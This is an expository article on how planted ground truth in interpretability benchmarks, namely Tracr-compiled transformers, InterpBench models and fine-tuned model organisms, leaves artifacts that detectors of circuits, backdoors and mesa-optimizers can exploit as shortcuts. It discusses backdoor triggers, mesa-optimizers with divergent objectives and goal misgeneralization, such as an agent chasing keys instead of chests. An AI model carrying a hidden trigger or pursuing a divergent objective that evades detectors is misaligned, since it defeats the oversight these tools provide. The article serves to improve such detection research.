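# Artifact Shortcuts in Detection Benchmarks Built on Planted Network Structure

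## Planted ground truth and the shortcuts it can offer

A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the resulting computation, and it is hard to work out from the weights. Researchers in interpretability and AI security therefore build detectors, tools that test a trained network for a particular hidden structure. One such structure is a backdoor (or trojan), a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. Another is a circuit, the subset of a network's components and the connections between them that carries out a given computation. A more speculative target is an internal optimizer, a search process inside the network with its own objective.

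To measure a detector's accuracy, its developers need networks whose structure they already know. They usually get these by planting the structure themselves. But planting may leave marks that ordinary training would not leave if it produced the same structure. A detector that relies on these marks can score well on the benchmark and still miss the structure in the networks that people use.

### Why ordinary networks cannot supply the answers

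*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever testing it on a known shape. If the image looks strange, there is no way to tell whether the lens or the specimen is the cause. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about circuits. A procedure for checking circuits deserves trust only if it separates true circuits from false ones, and nobody has a list of the true circuits in the networks that matter. Earlier evaluations relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which is slow and may give incomplete or wrong results. Lindner and colleagues mention the "induction head", a proposed account of how transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) pick up patterns from their prompt; later analysis had to amend it even for small models.

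Even an exhaustive search can leave several explanations that fit a network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. For a single subnetwork, several assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted the activations (the values that neurons take on a given input) equally well. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values act like the algorithm's variables when an experimenter changes them. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several places in the same network. Having several explanations is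 a problem for a benchmark, which needs a right answer in order to mark others wrong, but not for someone who only wants to predict or steer the network.

A network's accuracy does not narrow down which mechanism it uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reach 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

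However, He and colleagues also show that a finite experiment can settle specific claims about a mechanism at a stated error rate. For a given claim, let D* be the information each trial provides, under the best experimental design, to distinguish the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to eventually certify the claim, with error rate α, takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, with α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 interventions. In seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited.

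So some things about an ordinary network are certain. But the claim that a network has no backdoor is much broader than a typical circuit claim in this work, which is that some small set of attention heads (the transformer components that move information between positions in the text) carries the answer to a given task. Tests that never include the trigger, and never disturb the components that respond to it, return the same data for a clean network and a backdoored one, so D* is zero and no amount of such testing can certify the label "clean".

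### The mesa-optimizer

Labels are hardest to obtain for internal optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion it uses to rank its options is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two may differ.

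Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, an agent that heads for anything red earns the same reward as one that heads for doors. The two behave differently only in a maze that has blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

On this definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for anything. Observing a network's behavior is therefore not enough to label it, and people who look inside may still disagree about what counts as search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, argues that the question is very hard to answer for most networks. Read literally, the definition might already cover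 a transformer's attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweighs them. The post predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts spread through the network, rather than a separate search module.

The closest natural case is probably a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its training was model-free, so nobody supplied a planning procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network holds a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and causally influences them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the 96 channels in the hidden state store future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared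 with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and prunes the last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge.

This looks a lot like search, although the 2025 paper uses the term "planning-like" and 21 of the channels remain unlabeled. It is also some evidence against the forum post's prediction that networks will not solve such problems by applying one procedure repeatedly. However, that prediction has an exception for architectures with more recurrence, and the Sokoban network is recurrent. The plan serves the task that training rewarded, which is solving levels, so the case is evidence of learned planning and not of a divergent objective.

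Divergent goals appear in separate examples of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, as when an agent collects keys and ignores the chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no existing example comes close to a catastrophic degree of misgeneralization and that many rely on very simple systems. These examples are also of limited use for testing a detector, because they establish a wrong goal in behavior, and under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues that does not settle whether the agent searches at all. No undisputed case is available in which ordinary training produced both an internal search and a divergent objective, so the obvious substitute for testing a detector of mesa-optimizers is a deliberately planted mesa-optimizer.

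### How researchers plant a structure

The most direct way to plant ground truth is to write the weights instead of training them, either by hand or with a compiler such as Tracr, which turns short readable programs into transformer weights. The author then knows the algorithm, where each of its variables is represented and what every weight is for, so the label is complete. However, such a network resembles a trained one only in its architecture. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool may exploit this difference, and they advise treating success on compiled models as a "minimum bar" and not as full validation.

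A researcher can also prescribe the circuit and let training find the weights. Gupta and colleagues do this with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, replace a chosen component's activations with those from a different input, and make the corresponding replacement in the program the network is supposed to implement. The training loss penalizes any difference between the two outputs. A second penalty applies whenever a component outside the prescribed circuit changes the answer. This training fixes which component carries which variable, but leaves gradient descent to determine the individual weights and how each component performs its computation.

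Fine-tuning determines much less about the network. The researcher continues training an existing network, often a language model, on examples chosen to instil a behavior. Researchers call the result a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measure how often the model shows the behavior on inputs that contain the trigger and on matched inputs without it. A high rate with the trigger and a low rate without it confirm that the behavior is present and depends on the trigger. The procedure doesn't specify which components produce the behavior. That depends on what training happens to find, so the label describes only what the model does.

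In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed the same harmless quirks in small language models by seven training methods, tuning the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could read the quirk from the model's internals still depended strongly on the training method. As Wang and colleagues point out, a test on fine-tuned models assumes that these models are representative enough of deployed ones for the findings to carry over. Leaving more to training does not by itself make them representative, because the training that installs a quirk may differ considerably from the training that would produce it in practice.

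### Artifacts, shortcuts and necessary marks

Let Y be the target property that the detector is supposed to find. An artifact A is a measurable mark that planting leaves on a network but that Y does not require. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark by using A instead of Y.

Suppose that every network with structure Y in the benchmark shows artifact A and that no other network there does. A detector that reports Y whenever it finds A will have a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, the same as a perfect detector of Y. Outside the benchmark, its hit rate is P(A | Y) and its false-alarm rate is P(A | not Y), where the probabilities refer to the networks people want to check. For example, if Y is a backdoor and A is a large share of zero weights, the detector may miss a backdoor that arises without the planting procedure, because the network may not have unusually many zeros.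 It will also raise a false alarm on a harmless network that has many zeros because its developers removed unneeded weights to save memory. If P(A | Y) and P(A | not Y) are equal, the detector does no better than chance.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern throughout machine learning. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Fresh test data from the same source cannot reveal such a shortcut, because the correlation holds there too. Likewise, holding back some of the planted networks for the final test does not prevent this problem if they come from the same planting procedure,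 because they carry the same marks.

Some marks are legitimate evidence because the structure being detected cannot occur without them, whatever the origin of the network. A backdoor, for example, requires something inside the network to respond differently when the trigger is present, so a tool that finds this response is using a mark that every backdoor must have. A mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must represent options and an objective that ranks them. These marks are necessary but may not be sufficient, since networks also respond to many harmless features of their input.

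A mark may also be unnecessary for Y but still accompany it in most naturally trained networks. A detector that uses such a mark will work for as long as the association lasts. A benchmark that consists only of planted positives and ordinary negatives cannot distinguish these situations, because artifacts and necessary marks both line up perfectly with Y in it. Distinguishing them requires networks that have Y or the mark but not both, which is the idea of the four-group test.

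### Kinds of artifact and the AUROC score

Three kinds of artifact recur in benchmarks of planted structure. Two of them are weight statistics, which summarize the numbers in a layer (such as their mean, spread or largest value), and sparsity, which is the share of weights or activations that are zero or nearly zero. Both take little compute, and measuring them from the weights alone doesn't require running the network.

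Localization, the degree to which a function is confined to a few components, is harder to judge because ordinary training also produces some of it. He and colleagues found that three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, are enough to carry the answer in a task about who receives an object in a sentence. Localization is therefore an artifact only to the extent that planting confines a function more tightly than training would. The difference could be large for mesa-optimizers. If *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is right about heuristics spread through the network, a planted optimizer confined to one module is easier to find than a natural one.

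The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The positives and negatives may be whole networks, as in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, or connections within one network, as in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation of methods for finding circuits.

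A hypothetical detector scores each network by its share of zero weights. Three networks with a planted backdoor score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and two clean networks score 0.60 and 0.30. The backdoored network scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean network (the exception is 0.40 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In a second test, three networks whose backdoors arose in some other way score 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, and two clean networks score 0.40 and 0.30. The backdoored network now scores higher in only three of the six pairs, so the same detector's AUROC falls to 0.5. From the first result alone, a reader could not tell this detector from one that reached 0.83 by finding traces of the backdoor itself.

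## Tracr: programs compiled into transformer weights

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that translates programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. It follows the same procedure each time, and the networks it produces share several easily recognized features.

### RASP and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of its input. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in the examples here, a single character. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vectors, so they act as a memory that later layers can read, called the residual stream.

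RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that roughly match these parts. Its variables are sequences with one value per position. Two are built in: `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, so `3*indices` on a five-letter word gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, a program first uses `select`, which tests a yes-or-no condition on every pair of positions and returns a table of ones and zeros. For each row of the table, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. If a row selects the first two of three positions and the values there are 10 and 20, the result for that row is 15.

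The main example in the Tracr paper is `frac_prevs`, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the variable `is_x` has the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### From the program to the weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation. It then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number.

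In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately, using a library of hand-engineered blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP layers. If the input and output are both categorical, the MLP is a lookup table. If both are numerical, the MLP's first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges and its second layer assigns an output to each range.

Tracr compiles a `select` and its `aggregate` into an attention head, which has two matrices. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which positions the head reads from. If q is the vector at the receiving position and k the vector at a possible source position, their score is qᵀ W_QK k. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The value-output matrix, W_OV, determines which part of the source vector the head copies and where it writes the result. Tracr builds W_QK from the condition in `select`, with a 1 for each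 pair of values that satisfies it, and W_OV from the variable that `aggregate` averages.

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies W_QK by 100, which splits almost all the weight equally among the selected positions. Softmax also cannot represent a row that selects nothing, so Tracr requires every sequence to begin with a special token (BOS), which the head attends to when no other position meets the condition.

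The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. The fifth creates the residual stream and gives each variable its own directions, orthogonal to those of all other variables. The variable keeps these directions in every layer, even those that do not use it. Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every direction has a readable label. The sixth step converts the result into the ordinary weight matrices of a transformer without layer normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers include).

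For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs one MLP followed by one attention head, but the architecture always starts with attention and pairs each attention layer with an MLP. The compiled model therefore has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.

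On the input x, a, c, x, the first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both x's. The second attention layer then computes the averages. At the third token, c, the first x, a and c each score 100, the BOS token scores 50 and the final x scores 0. Softmax gives the first x, a and c a weight of almost exactly 1/3 each. W_OV reads `is_x` at these positions and writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` dimension, which is the correct answer.

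### The marks that compilation leaves

The construction makes it possible to count the zeros by hand. Consider a smaller version of the program with only two letters, x and y, and three positions. Its residual stream needs nine dimensions: two for the letters, one for BOS, three for the positions, one for the constant and two for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. W_QK then has 9 × 9 = 81 entries, and all the non-zero ones lie in this part of the matrix:

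| Receiving side | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

W_QK has seven non-zero entries out of 81, so its sparsity is 74/81, or about 91%. W_OV has only one, from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`, so its sparsity is 80/81, or about 99%. The seven non-zero entries of W_QK take only two values, which is also an odd weight statistic.

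Sparsity depends on the program, however. The condition `<=` holds for about half of all pairs of positions, so with 100 positions instead of three, W_QK would be only about 55% zeros. With `==`, it would be about 99% zeros. W_OV would have one non-zero entry in either case.

The activations are also sparse. In the 14-dimensional model, each ordinary token starts with only three non-zero entries (its letter, its position and the constant) and ends with at most five.

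Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. Tracr models have no superposition. Their variables also lie along the coordinate axes, so a person can follow the computation by reading single numbers. Lindner and colleagues call this alignment unrealistic and mention that rotating the axes would hide it.

The unused layers are the most obvious mark. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one that leaves the stream unchanged must output exactly zero on every input, as two of the four layers in `frac_prevs` do. The computation is also extremely localized, with all of it in one MLP and one attention head.

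### Learned compression

Lindner and colleagues showed that a network can compute the same fraction without this empty space by compressing the residual stream. They introduced a matrix W that maps the original D dimensions to a smaller number d. Every layer reads from the small stream through Wᵀ and writes its output back through W. They trained W and froze all other weights, using a loss that penalizes both errors in the final output and differences between the layer outputs of the original and compressed models.

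The `frac_prevs` model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to as few as six with essentially no loss in performance. With eight dimensions, the compressed model mostly kept separate directions for the letter x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, while the other letters were dropped and the positions shared directions. So the separate direction for every variable is an artifact of compilation that the computation does not require.

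But compression can make the label inaccurate, because the program may no longer describe exactly what the network does. A second program sorts a list of numbers. Its compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The compiled model stores each number's target position with one dimension per possible value, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

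Silent layers also output zero after compression, because the frozen weights of an unused layer still produce a zero vector, and multiplying that vector by W gives another zero vector. The attention head's value-output matrix still has low rank. In the compressed space it becomes Wᵀ W_OV W, which may have no zero entries, but W_OV has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row), and multiplying by other matrices cannot raise the rank. A detector that counts zeros in this matrix might fail after compression, while one that looks for silent layers or unusually low rank would still succeed.

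### Compiled models as test cases

Lindner and colleagues most emphasize using compiled models as test cases for interpretability tools, and eventually using libraries of these cases as benchmarks. One of their examples is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a layer's activations. Researchers often take its accuracy as a measure of how strongly the layer represents the feature. In `frac_prevs`, a probe for `is_x` should succeed on the input embeddings, before the first MLP has computed that variable, because the dimension for the letter x already holds the same information. In a trained network, it would be much harder to notice that the probe relied on the letter and not the computed variable.

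Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that RASP programs return definite values, while language models return probabilities and often have circuits that work by making some tokens more or less likely. RASP allows only all-or-nothing attention patterns, and the compiled model's layers come from hand-coded matrices. Better compilers could remove many of these limits, but Lindner and colleagues expect that compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones and more likely to fit the concepts researchers already have. They add that a sound method could fail on compiled models because it relies on some feature that only real models have.

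Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr models. If so, a failure on Tracr would be informative even though a success is not. Their argument seems plausible for a general-purpose method, but it assumes that the method does not depend on anything specific to training, and Lindner and colleagues leave open the possibility that it does.

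TracrBench is a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Most of the programs use between three and ten RASP functions. Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models could write the programs. GPT-4 Turbo did best in 2024, writing 57 of 101 programs correctly with 20 worked examples and five attempts per program. The same model passed 96% of the tasks when it could use Python. People wrote the remaining programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights differ greatly from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank.

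### Recovering the program from the weights

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used the regularity of Tracr's weights to train a neural network to reverse the compilation, taking the weights as input and returning the RASP program. For training data, they generated random programs by repeatedly choosing one of five RASP functions and filling in its inputs from the variables available so far. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly, which left about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each with its compiled transformer.

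The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from OpenAI's Whisper, which converts speech to text. It takes each weight matrix as one token, along with the matrix's shape, location and role, and produces the program piece by piece.

The decompiler was tested on 1,000 new programs in two modes. In the first mode, it was given the correct beginning of the program each time it predicted the next piece. It reproduced about 30% of the programs exactly, and 41% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, meaning that they computed the same outputs. In the second mode, it continued from its own earlier output, and 26% were exactly right and 73% equivalent. The second pair of figures is the one that matters for practical use, because the decompiler would have to work this way on an unknown network. The headline result, over 30% exactly right and over 70% equivalent, takes one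 figure from each mode.

Counting exact matches may understate the decompiler's success, since two different programs can compile to the same weights. Functional equivalence may overstate it because some functions are common enough for a decompiler to guess sometimes. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5% were duplicates. A comparison with a decompiler that never sees the weights would show how much guessing contributes, but Thurnherr and Riesen do not report one.

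They conclude that such a model can interpret the "simple form" of the weights. They also note that Tracr's weights are very sparse, apart from certain structured elements, while those of trained transformers are dense and unstructured. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would rule out using it on large models.

The experiment therefore shows that a program can be recovered from Tracr's weights without running the network, but not that the decompiler learned anything general about how transformers compute. It may have learned only Tracr's conventions for writing each RASP function into a matrix, which a trained network computing the same function would not follow. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest trying compressed Tracr models next, because training shapes some of their matrices, and building decompilers that look only for certain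 features, such as backdoors. Such a detector could also learn the compiler's conventions if its training data came from the compiler.

Better evidence about trained networks comes from a different method. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then intervene on its parts to find a small subprogram that is sufficient for the task. On small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, this often recovered simple programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training. So some trained transformers do implement short RASP programs, but the evidence is limited to small models with clean tasks, and it does not depend on the weights looking compiled.

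### Circuit discovery on Tracr models

Other researchers have used Tracr as its developers intended, to test methods for finding circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backward from the network's output and tests one connection at a time. It replaces the value that the connection carries and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the proposed circuit.

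Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with adapted versions of two earlier methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates each component's importance from gradients. The comparison covered two Tracr models, one for `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list, and three circuits that people had found by hand in trained language models. These three circuits concern Python documentation, comparisons between years and the recipient of an object in a sentence. The methods replaced activations either with zeros or with "corrupted" activations, taken from a run of the network on a different input. The table gives the AUCs for classifying connections as inside or outside the circuit, first with corrupted activations and then with zeros.

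| Task | Network | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | Tracr | 0.679 → 1.000 | 0.525 → 0.829 | 0.679 → 0.679 |
| Reversing a list | Tracr | 0.200 → 1.000 | 0.193 → 0.801 | 0.577 → 0.577 |
| Python documentation | trained | 0.982 → 0.906 | 0.937 → 0.428 | 0.805 → 0.805 |
| Comparing years | trained | 0.853 → 0.701 | 0.806 → 0.163 | 0.693 → 0.693 |
| Recipient of an object | trained | 0.869 → 0.539 | 0.823 → 0.486 | 0.789 → 0.792 |

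The scores below 0.5 don't necessarily mean that a method ranked connections worse than chance, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curves between measured points pessimistically. They also measured output change differently for the Tracr models and the trained ones. Even so, for ACDC and SP, replacing activations with zeros helps on both Tracr models and hurts on all three trained ones.

A component of a Tracr model that always outputs zero also outputs zero on the corrupted input, so replacing its activation changes nothing under either method. The same is true of a connection carrying information that the receiving component ignores. The gap would therefore not be explained by the parts outside the circuit already being zero, and Conmy and colleagues do not give that explanation.

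The more likely cause is the answer key. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the connection from the input to the attention head in the `frac_prevs` model. This connection gives the head only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the activation with one from another input therefore leaves the model working as before, while replacing it with zeros erases the positions and makes the model fail. Conmy and colleagues' answer key counted the connection as part of the circuit, which is right for zero ablation but wrong for replacement from another input. Miller and colleagues redefined the circuit for the latter and changed SP and HISP to operate on individual connections. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

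Conmy and colleagues write that they randomized the position information in the corrupted inputs for the Tracr tasks, because they would otherwise have missed components that depend only on position. That should have removed the problem Miller and colleagues describe, unless the published scores come from runs without this change. The perfect scores with a matching answer key are still good evidence that the methods were not at fault.

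The drop on trained networks may have a related cause. According to Miller and colleagues, the researchers who found those three circuits ablated components by substituting mean activations or activations from other inputs, never zeros. The answer keys may therefore omit components that matter only under zero ablation. Whatever the cause, a researcher who chose an ablation method by its Tracr scores would have picked zeros and done worse on all three language-model tasks.

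The zeros in a Tracr model make the task easier in another way. With zero ablation, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found the circuit for every threshold above zero. This makes sense because removing an irrelevant connection from a compiled model doesn't change the output at all. In a trained network, irrelevant connections usually have small effects, and the circuit that ACDC returns depends heavily on the threshold. We also can't use these two Tracr models to tell which method is best, because three quite different methods all got perfect scores on them.

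### Newer compilers and uses

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letters a and b in sequence. One checks for the pair jointly, and the other combines separate checks for each letter. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions of the 30 test sequences, so any method that tells the programs apart must be using something other than those outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from compiled programs, but translates them into transformers whose weight distribution matches that of trained transformers.

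Several newer compilers have other aims. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) use AlgorithmicLM to investigate how to combine compiled weights so that a network can run several algorithms together, according to the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026). Others add compiled parts to an existing language model. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) lists a processor, a version of it with parallel lanes, and a file system, all compiled into Qwen3.5 models.

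Their own system compiles a small neural network that writes children's stories one character at a time. They constrained training so that the network's hidden neurons output only 0 or 1 and most of its weights are −1, 0 or 1. The compiler turns this network into 40 layers, which they place in front of the 24 original layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger model handles the conversation, and the added layers write the story when the user wants one.

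This case is less artificial than `frac_prevs` in one respect, since training produced the computation and the compiler only copied it, but many of the same marks remain. Each neuron in the story network's second layer has at most 500 non-zero weights on its 4,096 inputs, so at least 88% of its weights are zero. Chawla and Dhiman also designed the added circuit so that all its nodes output exactly zero on ordinary text. A detector could find the planted layers by running the model on any ordinary conversation and noting which parts output only zeros, without learning that they write stories.

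## InterpBench: transformers trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to keep the known circuits of Tracr's compiled models without their odd weights. It is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a circuit chosen in advance. The researchers argue that circuit-finding methods have built-in assumptions about what networks look like, and that nobody can sensibly tune these methods on compiled models, whose weights and activations are mostly zero.

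For 85 of the models, the circuit comes from a RASP program. GPT-4 helped write 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench. The last model finds the recipient of an object in a sentence, using a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues ran their main tests on 16 of the program-based models and added the other 69 later without running those tests on them.

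### The interchange loss

To build a model, Gupta and colleagues first compile the program with Tracr. The compiled network, H, serves only as a specification. They then create a new transformer, N, with random weights and up to four attention heads per layer. Compiled networks usually have one or two, so the extra heads in N have no role in the circuit. They match each head in H to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of N, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer.

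The training relies on interchange interventions, which run a network N on one input (the base, b) but replace the output of a component V with its output from a run on another input (the source, s). Int(N, b, s, V) is the final output of N under this intervention.

The program `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of x's. With x, a, c, x as the base and a, x, x, a as the source, the source's values of `is_x` are 0, 1, 1, 0. Putting these values into the run on the base changes the output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If a component of N carries `is_x`, the same replacement in N must give the same four new fractions.

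In 2022, Geiger and colleagues turned this requirement into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). Its loss compares the two networks under matching interventions:

L_interchange = Σ Loss( Int(H, b, s, V), Int(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

The sum runs over pairs of inputs. V is a component of H that has a role in the program, and Π(V) is its counterpart in N. For InterpBench, Loss is the squared error if the program returns numbers and the cross-entropy if it returns categories.

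### The strictness loss

If a component has no counterpart in H, the interchange loss never involves replacing its output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose, for instance, that the circuit component computes 3x + 2, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The output is always correct. Replacing the circuit component's value on the base input b with its value on the source input s gives 3s + 2 + b − b = 3s + 2, exactly as in H, so the interchange loss is zero.

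But the other two components affect the output. With b = 1 and s = 4, replacing only the value of the component that computes x changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the answer key listed only the circuit component, a method that correctly reported all three would lose points.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, and they call the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT):

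L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, Int(N, b, s, U) )

Here U is a component of N with no counterpart in H, and y_b is the correct answer for b. In the example, the squared error for this pair of inputs is (8 − 5)² = 9, so training pushes the network away from this solution. A third term, the behavior loss, is the ordinary training loss without any intervention. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until, on all the validation data, the models matched H after an interchange and kept their answer when an off-circuit component changed.

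They then checked the trained networks by replacing each component's output with its output on another input and counting how often the final answer changed. In 12 of the 16 models, replacing off-circuit components had no effect to two decimal places. In the other four, the largest effect was a change in 9% of answers. Replacing most circuit components changed far more answers, often all of them. In models trained without the strictness loss, several off-circuit components had large effects, so the problem in the 3x + 2 example also occurs in practice.

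### Tests of realism

Gupta and colleagues compared these networks with "natural" ones, transformers trained on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, they measured the difference between the weight histograms using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

InterpBench also compares how the networks behave under ablation. For each network, it runs ACDC at different thresholds, sets every component ACDC rejects to its mean activation, and measures the resulting accuracy. In all 11 randomly chosen cases, the natural network's accuracies correlated more strongly with the SIIT network's than with the Tracr network's. The table gives the KL divergences and the average correlations over five cases, both relative to the natural network.

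| Network | KL divergence of weights | Correlation under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

A further sign of realism is that ACDC generally performed worse on the SIIT networks. Its AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version in almost every case for circuit components, and in all but five cases for connections. This suggests that the SIIT networks lack some of the features that make Tracr circuits easier to detect, although a circuit could also be hard to find for reasons unrelated to realism.

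For the ablation comparison, Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and natural networks the same architecture as the Tracr network, to avoid errors from having more connections. The correlations therefore apply to networks similar to the published models but without the extra heads.

### Similar weights and different mechanisms

The networks trained with IIT look at least as natural as the SIIT networks on both measures, even though off-circuit components affect the IIT networks' answers. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support any substantial claim. But even if the two kinds of network scored equally, these measures would not distinguish a network that follows the prescribed circuit from one that doesn't.

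A histogram of the weights ignores where each weight is, so matrices that compute different things can have the same histogram. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns two numbers unchanged, while a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) returns their sum and a zero. Both contain two ones and two zeros, but the first has rank two and the second has rank one. Likewise, shuffling the weights of a trained network would ruin its computation without changing its histogram.

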